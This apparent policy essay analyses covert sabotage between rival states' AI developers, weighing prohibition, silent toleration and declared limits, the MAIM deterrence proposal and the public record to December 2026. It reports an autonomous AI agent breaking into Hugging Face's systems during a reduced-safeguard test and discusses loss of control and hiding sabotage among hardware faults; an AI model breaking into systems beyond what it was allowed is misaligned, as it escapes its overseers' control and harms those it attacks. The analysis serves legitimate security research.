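# Covert interference between rival AI developers and the stability of the frontier AI race

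## The race, the interference and what "more dangerous" means

The frontier AI race is the competition between states, and the companies within them, to be first to build the most capable AI systems. A state that fears losing can speed up its own work or try to slow its rival's. Sub-threshold interference is a covert or deniable attempt to slow or damage a rival's AI development that stops short of what the target would treat as an armed attack. The threshold is the level of harm or openness above which other states expect the target to respond with force, so bribing an employee to corrupt software would fall below it, while bombing the developer's building would cross it. Governments have no settled rule about sub-threshold interference with AI projects. They could treat every act as a violation, quietly tolerate them all, or announce which they will accept. Each of these would be a norm,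 a shared expectation about what one state may do to another, and the choice among them depends on how much danger each adds to the race or removes from it.

A developer may find it hard to tell sabotage from an ordinary failure. Suppose it is training a large model on 100,000 chips. Training is the long computation that adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Some weeks in, the error measure that the engineers watch stops making sense and the run stops. The cause could be a failed chip, a programmer's mistake or a break-in by a foreign intelligence service.

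Accident is always a plausible explanation when a training run goes wrong. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a run of that size at Meta has a failure about every 18 minutes. On a recurring job with about 32,000 chips, hardware caused 78 per cent of the interruptions, and automatic tools handled many of them. The troublesome ones were 37 interruptions in which the arithmetic went wrong. Engineers traced these to seven machines, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion parameters had jumped by more than ten million. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes similar trouble at the Chinese company, where the same meaningless error value can come from bad data, a bug in the code or hardware that silently corrupts results.

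Finding the faulty machine does not show whether the fault was deliberate either. Meta's team tested a diagnostic tool by planting about 1,500 faults in dozens of training jobs, and the tool identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time. The tool traces which machine the others are waiting for, which does not distinguish a planted fault from a natural one.

Deliberate damage does happen. In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for having "maliciously interfered" with model training, as Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*. Posts on Chinese social media put the damage as high as $10 million and claimed that the intern had attended meetings about the problem while pretending to know nothing. ByteDance called the rumoured losses seriously exaggerated and said that its large models had not suffered. It then sued the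 former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Public accounts of the damage still differ widely, even though the dispute involved only one company and one junior employee, and the company held all the logs. Attribution, which means working out who caused an incident with enough confidence to act on it, would be much harder between two hostile governments. With eighty faults a day, a saboteur can hide a deliberate one among the accidents, and a wary government could suspect sabotage in any of them.

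### What a rival could slow, and who is racing

Frontier development depends on a few inputs, and a rival could cause delay by interfering with any of them. The supply of advanced chips is the most concentrated, with a large share coming from Taiwan, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Developers install the chips in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and cooling; Meta's 100,000-chip cluster spans several buildings. Skilled staff and a large body of software keep the chips working together. The product is the trained model, which is a file of parameters. Corrupting that file, or the process that produces it, slows its owner. Stealing a copy does not, though it shortens the owner's lead, the time by which the front-runner is ahead of the next developer.

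Computing power matters most for the pace of the race. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times more on it in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The data centres that supply it are also easy to attack. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own, according to Connor Martin's *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Hall's *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (2026) reports attacks in the Gulf as well. The Ukrainian and Russian strikes were open acts between states already at war, well above the threshold. They show how exposed data centres are, but they are weak evidence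 of what the United States and China would do to each other in peacetime.

Those two countries are the main contenders. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions at the frontier against a changing cast of dozens of Chinese developers. Estimates of the American lead agree fairly well:

| Source | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
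| Epoch AI | Models since 2023, on an index of general capability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre | The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro against the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, November 2026 | Leading laboratories in each country | 6 to 9 months |

Wang adds that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. The policy scholar Samm Sacks nonetheless calls the gap "narrow and fragile" in a report by Chan and Castillo (2026), *As the world debates the risks of AI*. The CAISI comparison covers only publicly released models, so unreleased work could make the true gap larger or smaller. If the lead is seven months, sabotage that delayed the front-runner by two months would remove more than a quarter of it. Hacking skill, which affects who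 can interfere with whom, spreads about as fast. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that models whose parameters anyone can download trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months.

Analysts disagree about whether China is racing towards either artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but denies that it is the "North Star" there that it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet". Rendall and colleagues go further, seeing neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race and noting that Washington has loosened its limits on selling powerful chips to China. Kyle Chan (2026),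 a Brookings Institution fellow, told a congressional committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

The contrary case rests largely on planning documents and research programmes. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, provinces began including AGI in local initiatives in 2020, and a State Council plan of August 2025 wrote AGI-linked targets into national benchmarks. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China's Embodied AI*, interpret the country's support for robots and drones as partly a different route to AGI, one that relies less on the large models Americans favour. But a government can fund AGI research and name it in plans while caring more about getting useful AI into factories. The documents do not establish that China would sacrifice much else to reach AGI first.

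Belief in an AI race is strong in the United States, and some of those who spread it stood to gain. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement from January 2025 in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." Within weeks Wang co-authored the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. For interference, belief in a race matters more than what China actually intends. Stokes doubts that AGI is China's guiding aim, but he still advises Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing it. He also notes that the two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI.

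### Two reasons to slow a rival

A government might interfere because it fears domination. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe the worry that a state that alone had very powerful AI might use it to design new weapons or mount devastating cyberattacks. It might even gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way indefinitely by every means of power. Its adversaries would then have reason to fear for their survival as independent states.

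Such an advantage may be impossible. To gain it over a nuclear power, a state would have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could bear. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will allow this. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he observes that a defender can use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks, and that an attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike in the real world. His argument seems strong on what AI can do but weaker as a forecast of what governments will do, because, as Karl Mueller points out in the same volume, leaders act on what they believe about the technology.

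A government might also fear an accidental loss of control by its rival, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct it. If the system were capable enough, the damage would spread beyond the country that built it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043.

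These fears lead to different choices of target. A government that fears domination wants to slow the leading developer, however careful that developer is. If it fears accidents, it wants to slow the careless developer and would have reason to leave a rival's testing staff and safety tools alone. The victim of a covert setback cannot tell which fear motivated it, and will probably assume the attacker was seeking an advantage.

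### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by changing what it expects to happen if it does. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm afterwards. For example, a government might threaten economic sanctions against any state it catches corrupting its companies' models. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. For example, a developer might keep verified copies of a half-trained model at another site, so that wrecking the cluster delays training by only days. Covert interference is hard to deter by punishment because the threat is empty if the victim cannot identify the culprit. Mueller makes this point about cyberattack, sabotage and assassination. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the lack of a clear American posture against theft and sabotage of AI a significant gap in national strategy.

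A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to feel safe make another feel less safe, so that both end up worse off. For example, an American laboratory might build a larger data centre to protect its lead, and Beijing might see this as a bid for dominance and speed up a programme it had been content to run slowly. Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of a race could cause a real one through roughly this sequence.

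A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The standard example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon. A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that the striker believes is imminent. The AI literature uses these terms loosely. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls a strike on American data centres and chip plants to stop superintelligence from being finished "preemptive", though it would be preventive in the usual sense. Patell and Guest note that specialists disagree sharply about how likely preventive conflict over AI is.

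Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. Missile submarines that an enemy cannot find are the classic way to support it, because a state that is sure it can retaliate does not need to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union endorsed the idea in a 1990 joint statement that gave priority to forces able to survive a first strike. Covert interference could weaken crisis stability, because a state that had found one intruder in its networks might wonder what else had been compromised and whether it was still safe to wait.

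### What "more dangerous" means

War between great powers and loss of control of AI are the two harms that matter for judging a norm. They need separate treatment because the same act can make one less likely and the other more likely.

Suppose a trailing state covertly delays the leader by three months. The trailing state then fears domination less and has less reason to consider a missile strike, so war becomes less likely. But the leader wants to make up the lost time, and the quickest way may be to cut safety work, which is the testing, alignment research and security that a developer does before using or releasing a system. If it does, loss of control becomes more likely.

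*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down and so relieve the pressure that makes accidents likely. But it adds that deterrence could be dangerous if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. The only threat left would then be a missile strike on a data centre, which would risk nuclear escalation.

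Even delay may not make the race safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks speed itself is the danger, because rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. On that view, a slower race is safer, provided the victims of interference do not cut more corners to catch up. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other's capabilities. If Kreps is right, secret sabotage does harm by prolonging that period and adding to the uncertainty.

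A judge therefore needs a rule for adding the harms together. Write Δw for the change a norm makes in the probability of great-power war and Δc for the change it makes in the probability of loss of control, and let W and C stand for how bad each would be. The norm makes the race more dangerous if

Δw × W + Δc × C > 0.

A hypothetical norm might cut the chance of war by two percentage points and raise the chance of loss of control by one. That would be worthwhile if the two outcomes were equally bad, but not if loss of control were more than twice as bad as war, as someone who expects it to end in human extinction would say. Because states would still interfere with each other to some extent under a strict prohibition, these changes should be measured against what states would do under another norm, rather than against a world without sabotage.

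Rendall and colleagues also list the risk of being overtaken. This risk explains why states might interfere, but it is a poor measure of common danger because one side's loss is largely the other's gain. Anyone who thinks domination by either power would be a catastrophe for everybody would need to add that risk to the sum as a third term.

The terms are best estimated in order, since each answer depends on earlier ones. The first question is which acts a tolerant norm would allow. The second is how much delay those acts would cause, because interference that causes almost none has little benefit to weigh against its risks. The next questions are whether the target would cut safety work to make up lost time, and whether the threat of further interference would make it conduct its research in secret. After those come the questions of whether retaliation would stay limited, and whether interference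 would replace a preventive attack or prepare the way for one. Choosing between prohibiting interference, tolerating it in silence and declaring limits to it is possible only after these questions are answered.

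## Which acts a tolerant norm would allow, and the case for it

Acts against a rival's AI project differ in what they do to it and in how visible they are, and a norm has to draw lines on both scales. By effect, the acts fall into five groups:

| Effect | What the attacker does | Example | Result for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | Learns about the project without changing it | Reading engineers' messages | No delay |
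| Copying | Takes the model, its outputs or the methods behind it | Stealing the file of parameters | No delay, but a shorter lead |
| Degrading | Makes the work go worse while it continues | Corrupting training data | A disappointing model, perhaps for no known reason |
| Disrupting | Stops the work for a time | Shutting down a data centre's cooling | An obvious delay |
| Destroying | Wrecks equipment or kills people | Bombing a data centre | Usually the longest delay |

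An act is secret if the target does not realise that anyone attacked it. It is deniable if the target knows that somebody attacked it but the attacker admits nothing, and open if the attacker takes responsibility. Attackers do not fully control which category an act falls into. For example, corrupting a rival's training data stays secret while the rival's engineers blame a bug, but becomes deniable once they find the intruder's code.

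Sub-threshold interference consists mainly of secretly or deniably degrading and disrupting a rival's work. Spying and copying do not slow the target, but a saboteur usually has to spy first, and a developer that finds an intruder cannot easily tell what the intruder came for. Secrecy alone does not keep an act below the threshold. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists steps that China might take against American AI, including secretly hiring criminals to blow up data centres and assassinating leading researchers. China could deny both, but Washington would be unlikely to treat either as a minor provocation.

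A norm about interference would leave export controls and ordinary recruitment alone because both are done openly. Export controls do slow a rival, possibly more than sabotage could. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that stopping evasion of the controls and acting against copying might lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. But a government that refuses to sell chips publishes the rule and applies it to its own exporters, so the target knows who is responsible and can respond through trade policy. Hiring a rival's engineers with better pay is also open, whereas secretly paying an engineer to stay and spoil the work would be interference. The targeted government may still see export controls and recruitment as part of the same campaign as sabotage, and respond covertly.

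### How a threshold forms

Nobody has negotiated a threshold for AI sabotage. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that adversaries can settle on limits without negotiating. They converge on lines that stand out, because each side can expect the other to notice the same one. His *Arms and Influence* (1966) gives poison gas as an example. Both armies can recognise a rule of "no gas", whereas a rule allowing some gas leaves them to guess how much, where and against whom. For AI, "no sabotage" and "no physical damage" both stand out, but "no more than two months' delay" does not, since neither side could tell when it had reached the limit.

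One prominent line in international law is the use of force. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other and preserves their right to defend themselves if an armed attack occurs. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that an armed attack differs from a lesser use of force in its scale and effects. The *Tallinn Manual*, which a group of international lawyers wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, extends this reasoning to cyber operations, counting one as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count. Malware that burned out a cluster's chips would therefore be treated like a bomb that did the same damage. The manual does not bind states, but government lawyers use it.

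Corrupting a training run is a harder case, because it may cost hundreds of millions of dollars without breaking anything. The manual's experts disagreed about a similar example, a cyber operation that crashes a major stock exchange. Some doubted that financial loss could ever amount to an armed attack, while others thought catastrophic effects might be enough. The law therefore gives less guidance on degrading than on any other kind of interference.

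States can also be more permissive in practice than legal experts are. Stuxnet, malware that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed uranium centrifuges in Iran. Some of the manual's experts thought this amounted to an armed attack, but Iran did not respond with open force. The UN Security Council passed no resolution about Stuxnet, though it had condemned Israel's open bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981.

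In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary norms for cyberspace. Under one of them, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure or impair its service to the public. A power grid clearly qualifies, but an AI training cluster may not, and each state decides for itself which infrastructure it considers critical. Cutting the power to a cluster would plainly go against the norm if nearby homes also lost power, while corrupting the cluster's data might not.

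Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett doubt that states learn their limits mainly from texts like these. In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), they argue that rivals in cyberspace are always in contact and always have something to gain from the next intrusion. On their account, rivals learn how far they can go by acting and watching the response, and so arrive at "agreed competition", a tacit understanding about which operations fall short of armed conflict. Suppose Chinese hackers read an American laboratory's email and Washington responds with criminal charges. After several such rounds, both governments come to expect this pattern. If somebody then tampers with a training run and Washington responds by disabling servers in a Chinese ministry, Beijing learns that Washington treats tampering as more serious than reading email.

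This seems a good account of how states came to tolerate cyber espionage. But it depends on repeated acts that both sides can see, and a government cannot learn where the limits are from sabotage that its engineers mistake for a broken chip.

### Three possible norms

Suppose a foreign intelligence service corrupts a training run and delays the developer by two months. Under a prohibition on any sabotage of a rival's AI development, the victim's government would be entitled to expose and punish the culprit, and other states would be expected to side with the victim.

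Silent toleration is a practice in which states interfere with each other, deny it, and do not treat such interference as a cause for war. The victim would repair the damage, perhaps do something similar in return, and probably keep quiet. Its government would not have accepted any principle, so it could change its mind at the next incident.

Declared limits are a norm that openly permits some interference with specified kinds of AI project and prohibits all other interference. For example, Washington and Beijing might each announce that they would accept covert disruption of a project in which AI systems design their successors without human supervision, but would treat an attack on a model that serves hospitals as a serious breach. Whether the two-month setback was acceptable would then depend on what the run was for.

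Sabotage would remain unlawful under either tolerant norm, silent toleration or declared limits. International law permits countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps, only in response to another state's wrongful act. Training a powerful model is not in itself wrongful, so a state that sabotaged one would struggle to use this defence. It could instead plead necessity, which excuses a breach that was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. That test might cover an AI system about to escape control, but probably not a rival's growing lead.

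### The argument for MAIM

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) makes the best-known case for allowing states to interfere. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is named after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without being destroyed in return.

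The case for a tolerant norm starts from the fears of domination and loss of control. Superintelligence might let a state escape nuclear retaliation by helping it find an enemy's missile submarines or build a defence against the enemy's missiles. Rivals therefore have reason to fear a project to build superintelligence whether or not the developers keep control of the system.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They imagine one system that works at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. Epoch AI estimates that the American lead averages seven months. With research moving ten times faster, a state that began its recursion seven months before its rival would make almost six years' worth of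 progress before the rival started, which could turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

The next step in the argument is that rivals can disrupt a bid for dominance. They could bribe or blackmail an employee to tamper with the model, or hack the training process so that the finished system performs poorly. If that failed, they could attack the data centre's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. The developer could not easily protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. A state considering such a bid would foresee these attacks and hold back, and the resulting stalemate would postpone superintelligence without a treaty.

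Delaney breaks the argument into three premises and gives a personal estimate for each, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The probability that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless is about 70 per cent. If it does expect that, the probability that it will carry out sabotage severe enough to delay American development by at least six months is about 60 per cent. If it does that, the probability that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war is also about 60 per cent. Multiplying these gives

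0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25,

or one chance in four that the threat or use of sabotage slows AI as MAIM predicts. Small changes matter a good deal, because raising each estimate by ten points brings the result to 39 per cent. The premises also affect one another, as Delaney notes, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The estimate is useful mainly for showing that someone can find each step more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

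Delaney also separates two claims in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper predicts that states will hold each other back by sabotage or the threat of it, and recommends that they do so, as the safest likely route to superintelligence. One could accept the prediction and still want to discourage the practice, much as a government might expect espionage and still prosecute spies.

### The escalation ladder

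Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, from the least provocative to the most:

| Rung | Acts |
|---|---|
| Lowest | Espionage against developers' messages, devices and buildings |
| Second | Theft of model parameters; covert attacks that degrade training or make chips fail more often |
| Third | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants; deletion of code |
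| Fourth | Physical attacks on data centres or their power plants |
| Highest | Large-scale attacks on many data centres; threats to assets unrelated to AI |

A tolerant norm would most naturally cover the two lowest rungs. The second rung is an odd mixture, though, because it includes stealing a model, which speeds up the thief and leaves the victim's work intact. A government that wanted to slow a dangerous project would have little reason to welcome another copy of its model.

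The third rung, cyberattacks on power plants, is harder to place. Hendrycks and colleagues put it below physical attacks, but the *Tallinn Manual*'s test is based on damage, so a cyberattack that wrecked a power plant would be a use of force just as a missile strike would. An attacker relying on the ladder might think it was still two steps from the top while the victim's lawyers were advising that the victim had a right to respond with force. A norm would have to settle this in advance, most simply by tolerating nothing that causes physical damage or cuts off the public's electricity.

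### Measures meant to keep sabotage limited

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect MAIM to be stable without deliberate work. They want governments to make the escalation ladder clear to each other, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want states to get better at cyber sabotage, reasoning that a government that can stop a project quietly has less need of missiles. They propose that developers build large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, to keep civilians away from any attack.

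The threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, which could also narrow the list of targets by showing that a data centre was only running services for the public. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether the site was complying, so that no foreign official saw the developer's secrets. They also propose keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, whom the threat of sabotage might not deter.

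The measure that departs most from ordinary security thinking is that states should leave their AI projects exposed to rival states. It is modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues would have developers protect themselves against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but consider protection against a superpower implausible and likely to provoke an attack. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe the same narrow range, in which security must be strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let governments watch and sabotage one another's projects.

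The leading American companies may already be in that window. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Financial Times report from December that places both companies at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, a research institute. Level 3 is enough to stop criminal gangs but does not reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic disputed the assessment because RAND had no access to its internal systems, although it had conceded in August that its safeguards did not cover the most sophisticated state attackers. Two former American security officials quoted in the report want the companies to protect themselves much better, whereas a supporter of MAIM would say that the weakness helps keep the peace.

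### Whether MAIM already exists

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI superpowers. This is partly plausible, since developers are exposed and the means of sabotage exist. But Hendrycks and colleagues also hold that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. No government has announced such a policy, and the shared understanding that would make sabotage a deterrent does not exist, or at least has not appeared in public.

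Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk, treat mutual sabotage as one of four possible futures. They call today's world "Light-Touch" because private companies develop AI with little government involvement. They judge that moving from that world to one of threatened sabotage would lower the risk of losing control of AI from high to medium (a negative Δc in the earlier formula) and raise the risk of war from medium to high (a positive Δw). These ratings are unquantified opinions. Still, they come from researchers who consider loss of control the default outcome and who, by their own view, would gain most from a slower race. Even so, they prefer an international agreement to halt development.

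### The case for changing the norm

Six months after the original proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argued in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that norms should become more accepting of efforts to disrupt the creation of superintelligence. Critics had pointed out that few governments regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They expect that states will find it easy to justify sabotage as self-preservation once officials understand what superintelligence could do.

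Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that sabotage is the aggressive act. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this description fits the state that seeks total dominance, and that the saboteur is defending itself. Their argument has some moral force, particularly against a government that has announced its intention to dominate, but it is legally weak. The right of self-defence depends on an armed attack, and even lawyers who allow a state to strike first usually require that the attack be imminent. A half-trained model is some way from being an imminent attack. A trailing state could also nearly always claim this defence by describing the leader's project as a bid for dominance.

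They also argue, more practically, that the danger exists with or without MAIM. Intelligence agencies already have a mandate to spy on rival technology and prepare attacks on it, and governments frightened by a sudden breakthrough may strike whether or not anyone has proposed a doctrine. They therefore see a choice between unplanned sabotage and sabotage with rules. The idea of agreed competition supports the same conclusion, because states that break a prohibition every month learn to ignore it. But the argument is weaker for corrupting a laboratory's training runs than for spying on it. Such spying is routine, while corrupting training runs is not known to be, and a norm that accepted it could make it common.

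Finally, Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could lead to cooperation. A government that fears sabotage has a reason to show its rivals that a project is harmless, and to accept inspections it would otherwise refuse. They hope MAIM will delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can check on each other well enough to enforce an agreement. Others doubt that the red lines are clear enough, that rivals could detect a dangerous project in time, or that sabotage would stop short of war.

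### Why a threat has to be known

MAIM and silent toleration would permit many of the same acts. Silent toleration limits the consequences of sabotage after it happens, while MAIM is supposed to prevent the dangerous project from starting by threatening sabotage. That threat can work only if the other side knows about it.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a state is considering a bid for dominance that would be worth V if it succeeded and would cost C either way. Let q be the probability, in that state's own estimation, that rivals will disable the project in time. Ignoring every other risk, the bid is worthwhile if

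(1 − q) × V > C.

If the prize is worth ten times the cost, the state will go ahead unless it puts q above 90 per cent. The decision depends on the state's estimate of q. If a rival ruins five training runs but the developer blames faulty hardware for all five, that estimate stays the same, and the rival has caused delay without deterring anything.

The calculation also helps with an objection from Rehman and colleagues, who argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having it sabotaged, and so might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states should aim their threats at especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and leave a safer path open. Call the value of that safer path S. The bid now has to beat it:

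(1 − q) × V − C > S.

If the prize is worth 10, the cost is 1 and a safer path is worth 4, a 50 per cent chance of sabotage is enough to deter a developer from pursuing the prize. But deterrence works only if the developer believes that rivals will leave the safer path alone, and under silent toleration nobody has said which projects are safe from sabotage. The developed form of MAIM therefore requires something close to declared limits, though Hendrycks and Khoja would deliberately leave some of them vague.

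They add that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a developer that expects sabotage will be deterred whoever carries it out. That is right as far as q is concerned, but it fits badly with their claim that a rival can learn from early acts of sabotage themselves that it has crossed a line. To learn this, the rival must realise that the damage was deliberate and have some idea who objected to what. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends certain attacks partly because they leave few signs and because training is unpredictable enough to hide them. A government can announce that it will sabotage certain projects and then conceal each act, but rivals will learn less from the acts it conceals well.

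Silence also has an advantage, because a public threat puts both governments' reputations at stake. A leader who has never threatened sabotage can hold back without losing face, and a victim that has never publicly said what it won't tolerate can let an incident pass.

### What is publicly known by December 2026

Most of the documented interference with AI developers is copying. The usual method is distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic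 model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in accusing these rivals of copying, but it had unusually good evidence. The copying went through Anthropic's own service, and the company matched account data to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Few victims of sabotage would have evidence this good.

The US government made similar charges. In April, a White House memo blamed actors based mainly in China, according to Axios's *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy dismissed the claim as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The agencies believed Beijing tacitly encouraged distillation without directing it, according to CyberScoop's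 *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they gave no direct evidence of state direction.

The advisory also comes close to officially endorsing covert degradation. The agencies recommend that American companies give suspected copiers poorer answers, for instance with shallower reasoning, and not tell them. A Chinese model trained on those answers would presumably turn out worse. This differs from hacking a rival's data centre, since the companies would be altering their own product for customers who had broken the rules. Even so, it combines a public policy with hidden acts, much as MAIM would. SecureWorld notes that honest heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers too.

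Cases of outright theft are fewer, and the state's part in them is hard to prove. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a jury convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of Google's AI secrets for China's benefit. The judge later set aside the espionage counts because he found that the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, Business Today (2026) reports. The convictions for stealing trade secrets stood, and Ding received a sentence of a year less a day, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Prosecutors had a named defendant and an eleven-day trial, and the espionage convictions still did not survive. A government that had only server logs would find it even harder to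 prove who ordered an attack.

Intrusions have also occurred, though hostile states did not carry out the best-documented ones. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* covers a reported theft that OpenAI had not confirmed in detail at the time. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) recounts how the security startup Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026. Hacktron used Claude to get in, as part of a bug-finding programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026).

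The same month, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its internal systems. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agent's actions but did not know which model was behind them. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible and had broken in during a test with reduced safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). During a confrontation between governments, a week would have been long enough to blame the wrong country. Google had found by February 2026 that state hackers had not breached frontier models (Paganini, *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks*, 2026).

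The clearest documented attempt to slow a rival used propaganda. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably run by a private Chinese company for provincial governments, that posed as Americans and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that in August the social network X identified about 200 suspected Chinese accounts with a similar message. The effect was probably tiny. OpenAI's investigation found that the campaigns it disrupted had failed to catch on, and 61 per cent of Americans already opposed new data centres in their area. The operation was deniable and aimed to slow construction, but it tried to persuade voters and damaged nothing, so it is only a marginal case of interference.

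As of December 2026, no state is publicly confirmed to have sabotaged a frontier training run. In the confirmed case of deliberate damage to a large developer's training, the person responsible was ByteDance's own intern, who had no known link to a foreign government.

The lack of publicly known sabotage is only weak evidence against a handful of hidden operations. If states had carried out five acts of sabotage, each with a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that all would have stayed secret would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. With fifty acts it would be about half a per cent, so a large campaign is unlikely unless secrecy is much better than assumed here. The record also means that states have had many chances to learn how a rival responds to copying, but almost none to learn how it would respond to a ruined training run.

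## How much delay interference buys

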